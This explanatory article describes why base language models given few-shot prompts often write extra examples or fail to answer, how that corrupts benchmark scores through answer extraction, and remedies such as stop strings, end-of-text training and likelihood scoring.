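# Language models that continue the examples instead of answering, and what this does to benchmark scores

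## How few-shot tests work and what the failure looks like

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark can hold thousands of questions, so a program usually scores the answers, and it has to find each answer in the text the model produced.

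Sometimes the model answers the question and then writes more questions and answers, or it writes a new question instead of an answer. The scoring program may then grade the wrong passage or find nothing to grade, and a model that could have answered correctly loses the point.

This happens mostly with base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text, on a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the best-known early example. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to respond to requests and then stop. OpenAI made one from GPT-3 and named it InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company tuned GPT-3 on good responses that people wrote to customers' prompts and on people's rankings of the model's own outputs.

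Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well write similar requests (explain climate change to a six-year-old, explain the big bang to a six-year-old) instead of answering. InstructGPT wrote a child's account of people going to the Moon and taking pictures. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the request were text on some web page.

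To get answers from a base model, an evaluator supplies a pattern for it to continue. A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by the posed question, which is the only one scored. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They drew demonstrations at random from each task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. They typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. The demonstrations did not change the model's weights. The researchers also ran zero-shot tests, with an instruction and no demonstrations, and thought these "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form an answer should take without seeing an example.

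### One prompt, four outputs

Here is a short constructed prompt with two demonstrations and a posed question:

```
Question: A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold?
Answer: 4 x 6 = 24. The answer is 24.

Question: Tom had 15 marbles and gave away 7. How many has he left?
Answer: 15 - 7 = 8. The answer is 8.

Question: A ticket costs 9 dollars. How much do 5 tickets cost?
Answer:
```

The right answer is 45. Real prompts look much like this. In *InfiX-V1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test their base model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Their prompt contains four demonstrations with the same two labels and also ends at the last "Answer:".

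The model now adds tokens after the final colon until one of three things ends the output. The model may produce the end-of-text token, a special symbol that marks the end of a text. AI21's *When will a language model stop generating text?* explains that the company's models learned this symbol from training texts that ended with it. The output may also contain a stop string, a piece of text such as "Question:" at which the evaluator has set the software to cut. If neither appears, the output runs until it reaches a length limit, which is 512 tokens for the MATH prompt. A rule then picks out the final answer (answer extraction), and the scoring program compares it with the answer key. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets the point only if the two are identical.

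Suppose the evaluator has set no stop string and uses about the simplest extraction rule there is: take the last number in the output. Consider four outputs the model might produce. The first is a clean answer, after which the model produces the end-of-text token:

```
5 x 9 = 45. The answer is 45.
```

A wrong answer has the same form:

```
5 + 9 = 14. The answer is 14.
```

In a run-on output, the model answers the posed question and then adds an example of its own:

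```
5 x 9 = 45. The answer is 45.

Question: Anna reads 12 pages a day. How many does she read in 3 days?
Answer: 3 x 12 = 36. The answer is 36.
```

And in a non-answer, the model leaves the posed question alone and begins a new one:

```
Question: A bus has 40 seats and 28 are taken. How many are free?
Answer: 40 - 28 = 12. The answer is 12.
```

| Output | Number the scorer takes | Mark | What happened to the posed question |
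|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | 45 | right | answered correctly |
| Wrong answer | 14 | wrong | answered incorrectly |
| Run-on output | 36 | wrong | answered correctly, then buried |
| Non-answer | 12 | wrong | never answered |

The model scores one out of four. Only the output with 14 in it is evidence of bad arithmetic. With the run-on output the fault lies wholly in the scoring, because the number 45 stands exactly where the demonstrations put their answers. The non-answer is more awkward. Its arithmetic is fine, but it is arithmetic about bus seats, and nobody can tell from it whether the model would have got the tickets right. (A non-answer is any output without a response to the posed question, so an empty output or a copy of the prompt is one too.)

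The scorer also found a number every time, so an evaluator who looks only at the results sees three wrong answers and no warning. A stricter rule that searched for a fixed phrase would at least have recorded a parse failure, meaning that it found nothing to score. The last-number rule can also err in the model's favour. If the answer to the invented question had happened to be 45, the model would have earned a point without answering the real question.

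Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used a scorer of this kind to test many models on school arithmetic with five demonstrations each. Their testing program, the open-source LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, took the last number in each response. They noticed that it marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written them in an unexpected format. When they extracted the badly formatted answers by hand for a subset of the models, their findings did not change much. This is only partly reassuring, because their main question was whether each model did worse on new problems than on a well-known older set. A formatting fault that affects both sets about equally would mostly cancel out of that comparison, but not out of a ranking of one model against another.

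XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has a "flexible" mode that also takes the last number. According to a comment in its code, it is safe to search only the last 300 characters because the final answer to a mathematics problem usually comes at the end. This is sensible when the model stops after answering, but if it continues for more than 300 characters, the real answer falls outside the searched text.

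### The behaviour in practice

Users also met this behaviour outside benchmarks. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *How to limit the response to only one complete result?*, a user described a prompt with four films, each followed by a sarcastic one-line summary, and then the title *Pretty Woman*. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised *Pretty Woman* as asked, then added *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Deadpool* and *Dr. Strangelove*, each with a summary in the same tone. This is a run-on output, as described above, and its first part was fine. The user had tried limiting the length, but that left some summaries unfinished. Others in the thread suggested using "Movie:" as a stop string, so that the output would end when another film began. One contributor puts an end marker after every example, which the model then copies.

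AI21 warns its customers about the same thing: after a few-shot prompt, a model may repeat the structure and generate additional examples.

The failure can also occur without demonstrations. In a later thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *How to stop Llama from generating follow-up questions and excessive conversation*, a user of Meta's Llama complained that the model kept generating questions and answering them. The prompt contained an instruction and some background text but no solved examples. Someone asked whether this was the base model, since base models usually behave that way. Switching from the base version of Llama 3 8B to the instruction-tuned version fixed the problem.

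*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Llama models on 200 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Before the team fine-tuned it, Llama 2 7B sometimes answered the question, then made up another legal question with options and kept writing until it reached the length limit. It did this whether or not the prompt included a demonstration. The team did not see this behaviour in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B they used. The invented material generally began with "Question:", so their extraction program could recognise and discard it.

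### Why base models still get few-shot prompts

Evaluators have largely stopped using demonstrations to test instruction-tuned models. Early tuning projects such as FLAN showed that a tuned model could answer questions zero-shot, on kinds of task absent from its tuning, but evaluators were slow to change their methods. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that his team still used a mixture of few-shot and zero-shot tests for its Tülu 3 models in the summer of 2024. By early 2025, he says, everyone was using zero-shot prompts for tuned models. Evaluators now typically send the question in the model's chat format, with a line on how to write the answer. For example, the instruction in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lets the model reason as it likes but requires the chosen letter inside an answer tag.

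Base models, in Lambert's words, "can't take a bare or formatted question". Wu and colleagues (2026) keep demonstrations for much the same reason, saying that a base model takes its output format from the examples and is less influenced by written instructions about format. *APTBench* (2025), which tests how promising a base model is for later work as an agent, uses three demonstrations for most tasks for the same reason. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) also shows the model five demonstrations, but avoids generated answers by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. With this method, called likelihood scoring, the model can't continue past its answer.

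Some recent base models, however, can be tested zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt. *No Second Run* (2026), from the developers of the model 801-30B-A3B, reports testing base models this way on all but two benchmarks. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B still needed a separate protocol, because its limited ability to follow instructions made its scores unusually sensitive to the prompt.

Few people outside a laboratory ever use a base model, so it may seem odd to go to this trouble. Developers do it because they have to make decisions about pre-training, the long first stage of training, before there is a tuned model to test. Wu and colleagues compared ways of enlarging a model partway through training by its average score on 11 benchmarks. Adding layers gained 4.8 points, and widening the model gained 0.7. At that scale, one extra run-on output per hundred questions, wrongly marked, would wipe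 out the smaller gain. (Their published prompts do come with stop strings, so this is no charge against their figures.)

### Knowing the answer and giving it in the expected form

The failure is a confound because the score depends both on whether the model can work out the answer and on whether it can give that answer once, in the form the scoring program expects, and then stop. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert notes that models given few-shot prompts commonly fail to follow the format and that evaluators count this as an incorrect answer. He adds that a bad choice of format can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

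*INCLUDE-2.0* concedes that its method may conflate regional knowledge with the ability to follow detailed instructions, but argues that any modern model should be able to follow such an instruction. That argument is reasonable for the 19 instruction-tuned models whose settings it describes, since a person using one would also want the answer in the requested form. It does not apply to a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and whose developers want to find out what it learned in pre-training.

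There is some reason to think a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. OpenAI described the tuning of InstructGPT as a way to unlock capabilities that GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. If that is right, a test of a base model's generated answers will miss a good deal of what the model can do.

On bar-exam questions, Llama 2 7B chose the right option 18.5% of the time before fine-tuning, averaged over all the prompt formats that Fernandes and colleagues tried. Blind guessing among the four options would get 25%. But the extraction program found no option letter in 42.7% of the responses, and the team counted those as wrong. Among responses with a letter, accuracy works out at about 32%. After fine-tuning on 20 questions per area of law, only 2.5% of responses lacked a letter and the score rose to 34.1%,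 or about 35% among responses with a letter. So most of the gain of nearly 16 points came from the model giving a letter at all. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 35.8% to 52.5%, but its accuracy among responses with a letter rose only from about 51% to 53%.

These figures are rough because they come from dividing averages, and the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it leaves unanswered. The answer letters were missing because of faults such as the model repeating a sentence until it reached the length limit without naming an option. Run-on outputs were not the cause, since the extraction program had already removed the invented questions.

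## Why models write another example

A base model estimates how a text that begins with the prompt would continue. It has no separate routine for answering questions. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of such systems, treats the prompt as the fixed opening of a sequence and conditions every prediction on it.

The prompt about the tickets looks like part of a school worksheet, with two solved exercises and the start of a third. Few worksheets have exactly three exercises, so a fourth is the most likely text after "The answer is 45." A model that writes one about Anna's reading predicts the worksheet well, even though the evaluator didn't want another exercise.

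### How often such a text would stop

An invented figure shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose worksheets of this kind end after any given exercise with probability 1/20, no matter how many exercises came before. A model that has learned this perfectly will give the end-of-text token a probability of 0.05 each time it finishes an answer. Nearly all of the other 0.95 goes to the line break before the next exercise. (Treating each step as a decision to stop or go on, followed by a choice of token, changes nothing in the mathematics, as Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove.)

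What comes out depends on decoding, the method by which the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. With plain sampling, the software draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. One output in twenty then stops cleanly after the posed question, and the other nineteen run on. The average number of extra exercises is

(1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 19.

About 60% of outputs would contain ten or more extra exercises, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. A limit of 512 tokens would cut the outputs off after roughly a dozen exercises.

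Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. If, at the end of every exercise, a line break has probability 0.95 and stopping has probability 0.05, the software picks the line break every time and the output never ends by itself, even though the model's probabilities imply that every worksheet ends eventually. The same can happen with nucleus sampling, a common compromise in which the software draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the line break exceeds it alone, so stopping is excluded from the draw.

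The stopping probability of 1/20 is made up, and a real model's would vary with the prompt and the position in the text. But greedy decoding gives the same result for any stopping probability below one half, provided that almost all of the remaining probability is on one token.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They constructed a model in which the end-of-text token always ranks last but its probability never approaches zero. Plain sampling from that model eventually ends, because the chance of having missed the token at every step shrinks towards zero. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling can both go on for ever, producing a text to which the model assigns zero probability. Their construction is a worst case, but greedy decoding also never reaches the token in the worksheet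 example, where it ranks second.

### Where the end-of-text token appears

A base model learns about endings only from the end-of-text tokens that developers put between documents. These are rare, making up 0.1% of all tokens in one recent training collection from the Chinese company Baidu. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020), a paper on OpenAI's older model GPT-2, describes the usual arrangement, in which a line break follows every paragraph except the last, and an end-of-text token follows the last.

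A few-shot prompt resembles the middle of a document. GPT-3's testers separated their demonstrations with one or two line breaks, which models have seen in training between parts of the same text. In a prompt with five demonstrations, another question follows every answer, so nothing suggests that the text should end after the sixth. If each example ends with an end marker, as in the film-summary thread, the marker becomes part of the pattern the model continues.

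Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) directly tested the role of the end-of-text token in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, after a fault in their training code. The Baidu team had trained an existing model on another 200 billion tokens. The model's scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell by almost half on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, so it looked as if the model had become worse at reasoning.

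They then examined 5,545 BBH questions that have a small fixed set of possible answers. The model gave the right answer first more often than before, but then kept writing. The scorer required an exact match, so it rejected most of these outputs. The model kept writing because the training code left the end-of-text token out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The tokens were in the right places in the data, but the model was never trained to predict them. The team repeated the run with the same data and settings, this time including the token in the loss.

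| | Before the extra training | After it, end-of-text token left out of the loss | After it, end-of-text token in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.3 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| Right answer comes first (5,545 questions) | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| More text follows that answer | 0.2% | 62.7% | 0.3% |

The faulty model began with the right answer in 69.3% of cases, but the scorer accepted only 37.3% of those, so the model scored 25.9% on these questions. The repaired model scored 69.1%, although it found the right answer no more often.

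The two runs differed in only one setting, so this is strong evidence that a model needs training on the end-of-text token to stop. It is weaker evidence about what a model writes when it doesn't stop. About 60% of the extra passages opened with the marker that starts a new web page in Baidu's data, so most of the time the model had begun another document instead of continuing the exercise. A model can therefore produce run-on text without imitating demonstrations.

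### How a model picks up the pattern of a prompt

To write a convincing fourth exercise, the model must also pick up the layout and the kind of task from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model adapts to the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In the best-known theory of it, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs what is likely to come next. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. In their example, the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

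In the theory, the model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts, each weighted by how well it fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

(The paper has an integral in place of the sum.) Each further example shifts weight towards the concept that the examples share. But a prompt differs from ordinary text because the joins between its examples are unnatural. In a real biography, an occupation might follow "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever would. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. They assumed that the separator between examples, typically a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than under another.

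They also built a small artificial dataset from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token from each. Two kinds of neural network trained on this dataset could learn from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The researchers then removed the hidden concepts from the data and found that they had been crucial to this learning.

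The proof covers only the answer to the posed question, but the same reasoning can be applied to what follows the answer, again with invented numbers. Suppose half of all documents that look like the prompt are worksheets, which end after any exercise with probability 1/20, and half are short quizzes, which end after any question with probability 1/3. Each time the document continues after a demonstration, it becomes less likely to be a quiz, because a quiz is more likely to end there.

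| Demonstrations in the prompt | Probability that the document is a worksheet | Probability of stopping after the posed question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 6% |

So demonstrations that make the task clearer also make the model less likely to stop after its answer. Xie and colleagues did not test this prediction, and a real model might behave differently, for instance if most lists in its training data have ten items.

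Researchers have since disputed whether in-context learning is really Bayesian. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the idea and lists later papers that relaxed their assumptions. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a framework by Dalal and Misra that supports the Bayesian view, and other work concluding that the behaviour of language models is "not Bayesian". *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes a position in between. The explanation of run-on outputs does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only the much weaker assumption that a model assigns a layout a higher probability the more often the layout recurs.

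Web pages contain few few-shot prompts, and a theory tested on artificial data does not show what in ordinary text could teach a model to do this. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models learn it from pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of text. One of their examples, from a passage about refugee health, pairs "mortality rates again in 2015" with "Infant mortality in 2013", which appears a little later.

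To find such pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2 for a single step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it had become better at predicting the last word of the later one. The strength of a pair is the improvement:

log p(last word of the later phrase, after the step) − log p(the same word, before the step)

If training on one phrase helps with the other, the two probably follow the same template. The team then damaged the strongest pairs by replacing the last token of each later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained the same models on text with as many random replacements elsewhere. They tested in-context learning on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

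Damaging the parallel phrases in the training text cut accuracy above chance by an average of 51.1% compared with training on clean text, while random damage cut it by 1.5%. For the second-smallest model, accuracy was 34.8 points above chance with clean text, 34.9 with random damage and 16.7 with the parallel phrases damaged. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the researchers left exact repetitions alone, so word-for-word repetition does not explain the whole effect.

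They also checked whether the models had become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models trained on the two kinds of damaged text did about equally well. The damage had removed mainly their ability to work out the task from the prompt.

The experiment covered only models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, all already pre-trained on undamaged text, and the researchers measured only the answer, not whether the model stopped after it. Still, the detected pairs included recurring text formats and patterns of line breaks, and the two halves of a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, far enough to span several exercises. The text that teaches a model to use demonstrations probably also teaches it to write more of them, but the researchers did not test this.

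Later work, mostly on artificial tasks, supports the general link between in-context learning and training data. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows mathematically that a model's in-context performance on one task depends on the other tasks in its training data, regardless of the network's design. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found experimentally that repetition within a training text made in-context learning appear four times sooner, but too much repetition led the models to learn strategies that did not work on new data.

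Models also fail to continue some patterns. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024) describes models trained on sequences in which the third symbol in every group of three repeats the first (a b a, c d c). When given a prompt in which the third symbol repeats the second instead (a b b, c d d, e f), none produced the missing f. So a base model is most likely to continue a prompt whose layout resembles text in its training data, and evaluators mostly use the question-and-answer layouts that are common on the web.

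### Why some outputs contain no answer

A run-on output answers the question but continues past the point where it could have ended. When a model writes a new question instead of answering, the error starts at the first token, so it depends on how the prompt ends.

The ticket prompt ends with "Answer:", and hardly anything except an answer makes sense after that. Without this last line, it would end with the question. An answer could follow, but so could another question, since many worksheets list the exercises together and print the solutions elsewhere. The two demonstrations count against that reading because each has its answer directly below. A prompt with no demonstrations and no place for an answer offers no such guidance, which fits Leike's report of GPT-3 adding further requests to the one about the moon landing. (Some base models, Qwen2.5 among them, answer without any template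 at all.)

A model may also continue the question itself if it looks unfinished. After "How much do 5 tickets cost", with no question mark, a natural continuation is "if children pay half price?" If the prompt already looks finished, the model may produce the end-of-text token at once, leaving the output empty. Better wording can fix many of these prompts.

Other outputs start on the right question but never answer it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task was to find the date a week before March 5, 1973. The model kept repeating "March 5, 1973 minus 7 days" without naming an option. Fernandes and colleagues saw Llama 2 get stuck in a similar way on the bar exam. Neither model was following a pattern set by demonstrations.

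Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that it is too simple to attribute the extra examples to an early checkpoint that has learned to copy patterns but not yet to perform tasks. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. They tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 on prompts in which the pattern of the answers conflicts with the task. In one test, the demonstrations are subtractions and additions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the question is 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence gives 4.

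The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version followed the pattern much more consistently. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so an evaluator could not have seen the problem from them. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

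For this test Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so that trouble with extracting answers could not affect the result. The swing shows that a model's tendency to follow the pattern in its prompt can change abruptly late in training, so two neighbouring checkpoints may need separate checks for non-answers even if their benchmark scores have been stable. The swing doesn't directly measure how often a checkpoint fails to answer or to stop, since the output 4 is still an answer, though a wrong one.

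### Why fine-tuned models sometimes run on

Fine-tuning on complete responses should stop run-on outputs, since every response in the training data can end with an end-of-text token. The change required may be quite small. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) combines a pretrained model with a few hand-written rules that adjust token probabilities, one of which makes the end-of-text token more likely. When a fine-tuned model still runs on, the problem may be in how its developers prepared the training data or in the software that runs the model.

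The best-understood fault involves padding. Training software processes examples in batches, and all the examples in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. It ignores the padded positions when computing the loss, because they contain nothing worth learning. However, many base models have no padding token, and a common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding too.

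That is where it goes wrong. The software finds the padding by looking for its token number, and the real end-of-text token after the response now has the same number. The software can't tell them apart and ignores both. For a training response that ends in "45." the result is this:

| Token in the training example | Counts in the loss with a separate padding token? | Counts in the loss with a shared token? |
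|---|---|---|
| 45 | yes | yes |
| full stop | yes | yes |
| end-of-text | yes | no |
| padding | no | no |

The model learns to write "45." but gets no training on what to do next. The loss still goes down, because the software calculates it only from the remaining positions. In the Hugging Face thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user had put end-of-text tokens into the training data. The loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote until it reached the length limit. Another user with the same problem traced it to the shared token.

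Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn against the shortcut for this reason in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and write that a model with the fault would often keep producing summary text without stopping. Their final models, trained with a separate padding token, always learned to end their summaries. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) also uses a separate padding token, either a reserved token or the token for unknown text.

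Forum reports and practical advice would be thin support on their own, but Li and colleagues tested the decisive step, leaving the end-of-text token out of the loss. They compared pre-training with and without this step, holding everything else fixed. Fine-tuning uses less data and starts from a model that has already learned something about where texts end, so the size of the effect could differ there, though its direction is hard to doubt.

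Errors with this token can also have the opposite effect. A user in the same Hugging Face thread fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 and got a model that wrote only end-of-text tokens. Turning off a setting that adds the token automatically fixed the problem. This is a single report, but it shows how a fine-tuned model can give empty outputs even when its loss looks normal.

Training data can make a model less likely to stop writing. According to *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), earlier research found that models tuned to write long image captions often kept writing after they had described everything in the picture, partly because tuning had lowered the probability of the end-of-text token.

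Few-shot training data could have a similar effect. Suppose each training text consists of eight solved questions, with an end-of-text token only after the eighth. If the loss covers the whole text, the model is trained to write another question after seven of the eight answers and to stop only after the last. Computing the loss only on the final answer and its end-of-text token would avoid this.

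The evidence that tuning on few-shot examples makes models write another example is weak. In the Hugging Face thread *Generated responses too long/repetitive/redundant?*, the user benjw described an instruction-tuned model from Together that classified a news article correctly, then generated more articles and classified those too. Another user asked the same model for the capital of France. It answered "Paris", then generated and answered a question about which river runs through the city, and returned to the question about the capital. This is what one would expect from tuning on few-shot examples, but the thread doesn't establish what the tuning data looked like. benjw wondered whether the prompt lacked the template used in tuning, but got no answer on this point. Together advised setting a stop string or a length limit.

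Chat models also use a token to mark the end of a turn, which may differ from the end-of-text token. Software that stops only at the end-of-text token will then keep generating text past the end of the turn. In *Not stopping after first generation*, Techinix gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 a chat prompt with five examples. The model answered in the right format, but then generated an apology for a mistake, a correction, thanks to the user for the correction, and a long series of turns about waiting for the next text.

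This too is a user report, but the raw output makes the cause fairly clear. An end-of-turn token appears directly after the first response and after each invented turn. The model had ended its turn correctly, but the software kept generating text. Another user fixed the same problem by adding the end-of-turn token to the list of tokens that stop generation, and a member of Meta's team later credited a contributor with fixing the fault.

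## Writing the prompt and choosing how to measure

To test a base model, an evaluator first has to choose between marking the answers it writes, as in the ticket example, and likelihood scoring. Likelihood scoring takes the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, which rules out run-on outputs and non-answers.

Likelihood scoring is convenient for multiple-choice questions because, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, nobody has to extract an answer from the output, and it gets meaningful results from base models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, scores base models by likelihood and tuned models by their generated answers. Likelihood scoring is also informative for models too weak to write correct answers. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), every model tested, up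 to about a billion parameters, scored under 3% on generated mathematics and code, which is too low to compare them.

Generated answers are the better choice when the model needs to work something out in writing, when the output is a program that has to run, or when there is no list of candidate answers. They are sometimes the only choice, because many companies that offer models over the internet do not reveal their models' probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. However, scores based on generated answers depend heavily on the prompt.

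### A plain prompt for generated answers

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, designed a prompt specifically for base models. They had found that such models cope badly with complex instructions and may go on to write another question. Their prompt therefore replaces the instruction with two labels, "Problem:" and "Solution:". It includes demonstrations that reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and "Problem:" also serves as the stop string. With one demonstration, the ticket question would look like this:

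```
Problem: A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold?
Solution: Let's think step by step. 4 x 6 = 24.
The final answer is \boxed{24}

Problem: A ticket costs 9 dollars. How much do 5 tickets cost?
Solution:
```

If the model begins another exercise in the same format, the software ends the output at "Problem:". (A badly chosen stop string can cut off a good answer.)

The team compared four prompts on six open base models, always with greedy decoding. The usual prompt for tuned models was the starting point. It tells the model that it is an expert, asks it to reason step by step and box its answer, and then gives the question without a label. The second prompt adds demonstrations to this instruction. The third is the plain prompt without demonstrations, and the fourth is the full method. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, five of mathematics and one of logic:

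| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and demonstrations | Plain prompt | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.5 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

With the instruction alone, Llama-3.1-70B seems very weak at mathematics and trails the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 38 points. With the full method, it trails by 6 points. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from how the two models responded to the prompt. A more lenient judge, which ignored the format of the answers, also scored the full method higher in the three cases checked, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

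The full method was the best of the four in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Four of the eight exceptions involve Qwen2.5-72B, which did better with the bare instruction on three of the mathematics benchmarks. A strong recent base model may need little of the help that the full method provides.

Luan and colleagues did not test the stop string separately. Their comparison varies the wording and the demonstrations, so the demonstrations may account for all of Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 15.8 to 36.9, or the stop string may account for part of it. Their effects probably depend on each other, since the stop string removes the extra exercises that demonstrations encourage. Running the full prompt with and without the stop string would have shown how much each contributes.

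The Minerva Math scores in the plain-prompt column also look unreliable. Without demonstrations, four of the six models scored exactly zero on this benchmark, including Qwen2.5-72B, which got 36% with the instruction. A zero from a model that can score 36% suggests that the scoring program could not find its answers. The other two models' published Minerva Math scores are identical to their scores on the neighbouring benchmark, CollegeMath, which looks like a copying error. If their true scores were also zero, the average for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, would be 14.2 instead of 15.8.

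### Does a better base score predict a better tuned model?

Developers test base models partly to decide which one to tune. Luan and colleagues therefore checked whether base models and their tuned versions came out in the same order, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. The six Llama models tested make 15 pairs. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, the instruction prompt put 11 of the pairs in the same order as the tuned models, for a τ of 0.47. The full method put 14 in the same order, for a τ of 0.87. The average τ over the six benchmarks rose from 0.41 to 0.78.

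These six models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and any reasonable test should rank the largest above the smallest. So 0.41 is a very poor result for the instruction prompt, and 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds. The team also tried 16 checkpoints from their own training runs, all tuned in the same way. There the average τ rose only from 0.07 to 0.26. At 0.26, about 63% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A developer choosing between similar checkpoints is closer to this second case and should not rely much on a small difference in base scores.

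### When demonstrations made a model worse

In the table above, adding demonstrations to the instruction helped the Llama and Gemma models but hurt both Qwen models. The scores of Qwen2.5-72B on the separate benchmarks are stranger still:

| Benchmark | Instruction | Instruction and demonstrations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 74.3 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| MGSM, Chinese part | 68.4 | 6.4 | 81.6 |
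| Gaokao2023EN | 61.3 | 4.9 | 55.1 |
| CollegeMath | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.3 |
| Minerva Math | 36.0 | 34.9 | 29.0 |
| Multi_LogiEval | 68.9 | 71.5 | 74.0 |

One model solved 68% of the school arithmetic problems in MGSM. Its score fell when the prompt included solved examples, but it had not lost the ability to solve the problems, since it solved 82% with the full method, which also includes demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell in the same way, from 61.6 to 10.8.

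Run-on outputs are a possible cause of the drop. Luan and colleagues do not explain it, so this is an inference from the prompt's layout. In the prompt with an instruction and demonstrations, questions and answers follow one another without labels. After its answer, the model can begin a new question without first writing "Problem:", so that stop string would not have ended the output. If the extraction rule then takes the last number or the last box, the score is based on the answer to a question the model invented. The prompt also ends with the posed question, with no "Solution:" after it, so the model may add another question before answering.

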